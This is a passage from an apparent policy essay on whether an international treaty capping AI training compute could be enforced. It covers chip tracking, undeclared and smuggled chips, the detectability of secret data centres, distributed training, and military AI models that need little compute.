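Low limits also increase the number of sites that inspectors have to know about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s.

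For these reasons, Barnett thinks governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would also have to restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or easier to train across scattered sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers describes over 20 ways to check compliance, including international search warrants and automated reviews of training code that involve a person only when necessary. Protection for whistleblowers would be the easiest to introduce.

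Restricting research brings back the difficulties that chip tracking was supposed to avoid. A new training method can exist in one person's notebook, and to find it, inspectors would have to read source code and question scientists, which would reveal far more than counting chips does. Barnett points out that a state would also have to prove that it had no classified research programme, perhaps by opening its most sensitive military sites.

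He sees one advantage for inspectors. Few people can advance the most capable models, so a government could hardly recruit the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. That advantage will disappear if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

### Ability that a training limit misses

Training compute is only a rough guide to ability, even at a single moment. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about half a year earlier. OpenAI had apparently taken a smaller model and put more work into post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. That gap is about a year's progress, since the best models have been gaining about 0.55 a year.

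In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones from a year or so earlier. If governments used thresholds anyway, she wanted them to adjust the thresholds over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

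Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds that year as a first filter. Officials can estimate a run's compute before it starts, and a high threshold affects only a few wealthy developers. Officials would then look more closely at the models above the threshold. This is a good defence of a national rule that leads to safety tests, but a weaker defence of a treaty whose inspectors only add up compute, because they have no second step for correcting mistakes.

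Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same peak performance. A limit on compute would still keep developers from following that trend, but GPT-5 shows that it would not stop their models from improving.

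A treaty can also count the compute used to train a model further. Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, and another proposal would require a licence for any change that makes a model more capable. Counting compute can detect changes that take a lot of it, but not improvements that take almost no compute, such as better instructions or better software tools for the model.

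Developers can also get better answers by letting a finished model work for longer, as they do with reasoning models. A limit on training would not restrict this. Barnett replies that if dangerous results require enormous amounts of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those clusters. But he concedes that governments might have to monitor inference as well as training.

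Inspectors would then need to know which of the two a chip was doing. MIRI's summary describes a program that detects training from a chip's memory and power use, without reading what is on the chip. Another paper shows that inspectors can reproduce a model's answers exactly if they know how the owner set up the hardware and software, which makes false declarations easier to expose.

These tools work best on pure training or pure inference. Reinforcement learning mixes the two, because the model has to attempt a problem before it can learn from the result. Barnett suggests that if inspectors could not tell training from inference, states could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm that the chips had no power. That check would be very reliable, but everyone could no longer use the AI systems that the treaty was meant to allow.

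### Chips that nobody has declared

A directory that starts at the factory does not cover chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million leading AI chips, and that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of these owners, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

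A million chips is enough for 34 simultaneous runs the size of the example. That is the most that could be hidden, since the chips probably have many owners who are hiding nothing. It is also easier to find out who owns chips than where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the world's chips, partly because it focused on the biggest sites.

Smuggled chips are harder to trace because they may leave no honest sales records. Outsiders know so little about the trade that a 2025 CNAS report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist gave a wide range for the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. If one organisation had gathered them all in one place, 140,000 chips would be enough for almost five of the example runs.

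China also makes its own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. His department runs the export controls meant to hold Huawei back, so it had an interest in a low figure. Output may well have grown since. Domestic production is a bigger problem for those controls than for a treaty, because if China joined, inspectors would count its factories' output as in any other member country. A treaty without China would lack one of the two countries that matter most, whether or not China made its own chips.

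New chips should remain much easier to track than existing ones. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for such chips infeasible today. If inspectors tracked all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began.

A search could still miss some chips. Barnett warns that states expecting a treaty might stockpile chips beforehand. Old chips wear out, but better algorithms could make the remaining ones more useful each year, so a hidden stockpile could become more dangerous even as it shrinks.

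### How large a secret data centre could be

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that satellites can detect most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, if the owner makes no effort to hide them. The clearest sign is the cooling equipment. A site of that size needs about 2,000 square metres of floor, and its cooling towers or large chillers look out of place beside such a small building. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

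A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single open-source study, in which a program classified satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, of which the sample contained only four. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

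Electricity records help in a similar range. Unlike most offices, a data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, but so do refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A steady load of 10 megawatts would therefore give inspectors a reason to visit but not prove a violation. Building permits, sales records and employees who talk can also reveal a site, though a smaller site has fewer of them.

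Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively hides it, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post announcing their paper, gives 10,000 as the point at which enforcement probably fails and says that concealment may raise that number. A reader objected, quoting the paper's statement about 100,000. The objection is fair, because a government breaking a treaty would try to hide the site.

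The example run falls inside this range. If a state stretched it over a year, it would draw 11 megawatts, barely more than the smallest site that satellites can detect when the state isn't hiding it. So a ban on runs of 10^26 FLOP already depends on spies, informants and chip records as much as on satellites.

More efficient chips will make the search harder. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google data centre has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. Epoch AI expects the site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that efficiency, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 8,400.

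A secret site could not match the largest open ones. Even one with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have only 4 per cent of the 2.5 million that Epoch AI projected for the largest run. But if efficiency rose sixfold a year, the secret site could repeat that run's result less than two years later, or about three years later if efficiency rose threefold a year. A state could then use secret development to catch up with a model, though not to overtake everyone. Catching up would still be a serious problem if the treaty exists because states consider the model itself too dangerous to build.

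### Training spread over many sites

A state can spread its chips across more than one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse in policy debates: distributed training, in which a developer uses several clusters for one run, and decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute the computing power. Both have become more practical as researchers have reduced the data that chips must exchange, and both make a run harder to detect and to shut down.

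Training a model across dispersed chips was already practical on a small scale in 2022, when researchers at the company Together trained GPT-JT on various chips linked by slow internet connections, according to CyberScoop. Robi Rahman of MIRI has since simulated much larger runs. According to MIRI's summary, he found that a developer could exceed 10^26 FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware, in clusters too small to require monitoring under existing or proposed rules. The chips for the example run cost about $870 million in a single data centre, so dispersal could make the hardware more than four times as expensive. Rahman considers the price unappealing but not prohibitive.

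His result comes from a simulation based on published experiments, and nobody has shown that such an operation could run for months without being discovered. It would need many buildings and a lot of equipment and staff, any of whom could reveal it. It would also need more chips than a single data centre, so a state would have more purchases to explain.

Rahman proposes countermeasures such as chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware. Barnett adds a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters and suggests that internet providers could look for unusual traffic, though he thinks a competent adversary might avoid detection. Each of these measures makes the treaty more intrusive. A rule that began with a few hundred giant data centres would gradually extend to ordinary businesses and their internet connections.

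Smaller data centres already go unnoticed even when no one is trying to cheat. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says its list of data centres is more likely to miss those below 100 megawatts, and that many of these sites together could hold a significant amount of compute.

### Weapons that need very little compute

Epoch AI also warns that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies rent computing power under agreements that are sometimes secret. The analysis will not show whether a model is meant to help officers choose targets, either. If a limit has no exemptions, inspectors do not need to know this about large training runs, but most of the AI in weapons comes from much smaller ones.

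Take the vision model with 25 million weights that could inspect crops or pick targets. A typical network of this size does about 8 billion operations to process one picture, and training takes roughly three times as many. Showing it 1.3 million pictures 90 times takes

*8 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.3 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP*.

One chip from the example run could do this in about two hours. The strictest proposal would begin monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, more than 3,000 times as much compute. An army would want a better model and many rounds of testing, but it could use a thousand times as much compute and still stay below that threshold or any other plausible one.

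The old arguments about signature and dual use still apply to weapons almost unchanged. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, though the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors could distinguish them by measuring neutrons because they carried different warheads. No such measurement exists for two drones with the same chip but different software, and the world's chip records would not help inspectors tell them apart.

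Chip tracking could cover the largest military models, but only if armies admitted inspectors to their data centres. Robert Trager, a political scientist, told CyberScoop in 2023 that major powers had never agreed to limit a technology they saw as very important to their security and had no military substitute for. His claim is hard to test, because a sceptic of arms control can always say that any weapon states did limit was not important enough. Still, he probably identified why states would refuse inspectors.

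Barnett also warns that governments may keep many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to include them in any count. If a treaty exempted those sites, a government could carry out the whole forbidden run in one of them while inspectors found every civilian chip where it should be.
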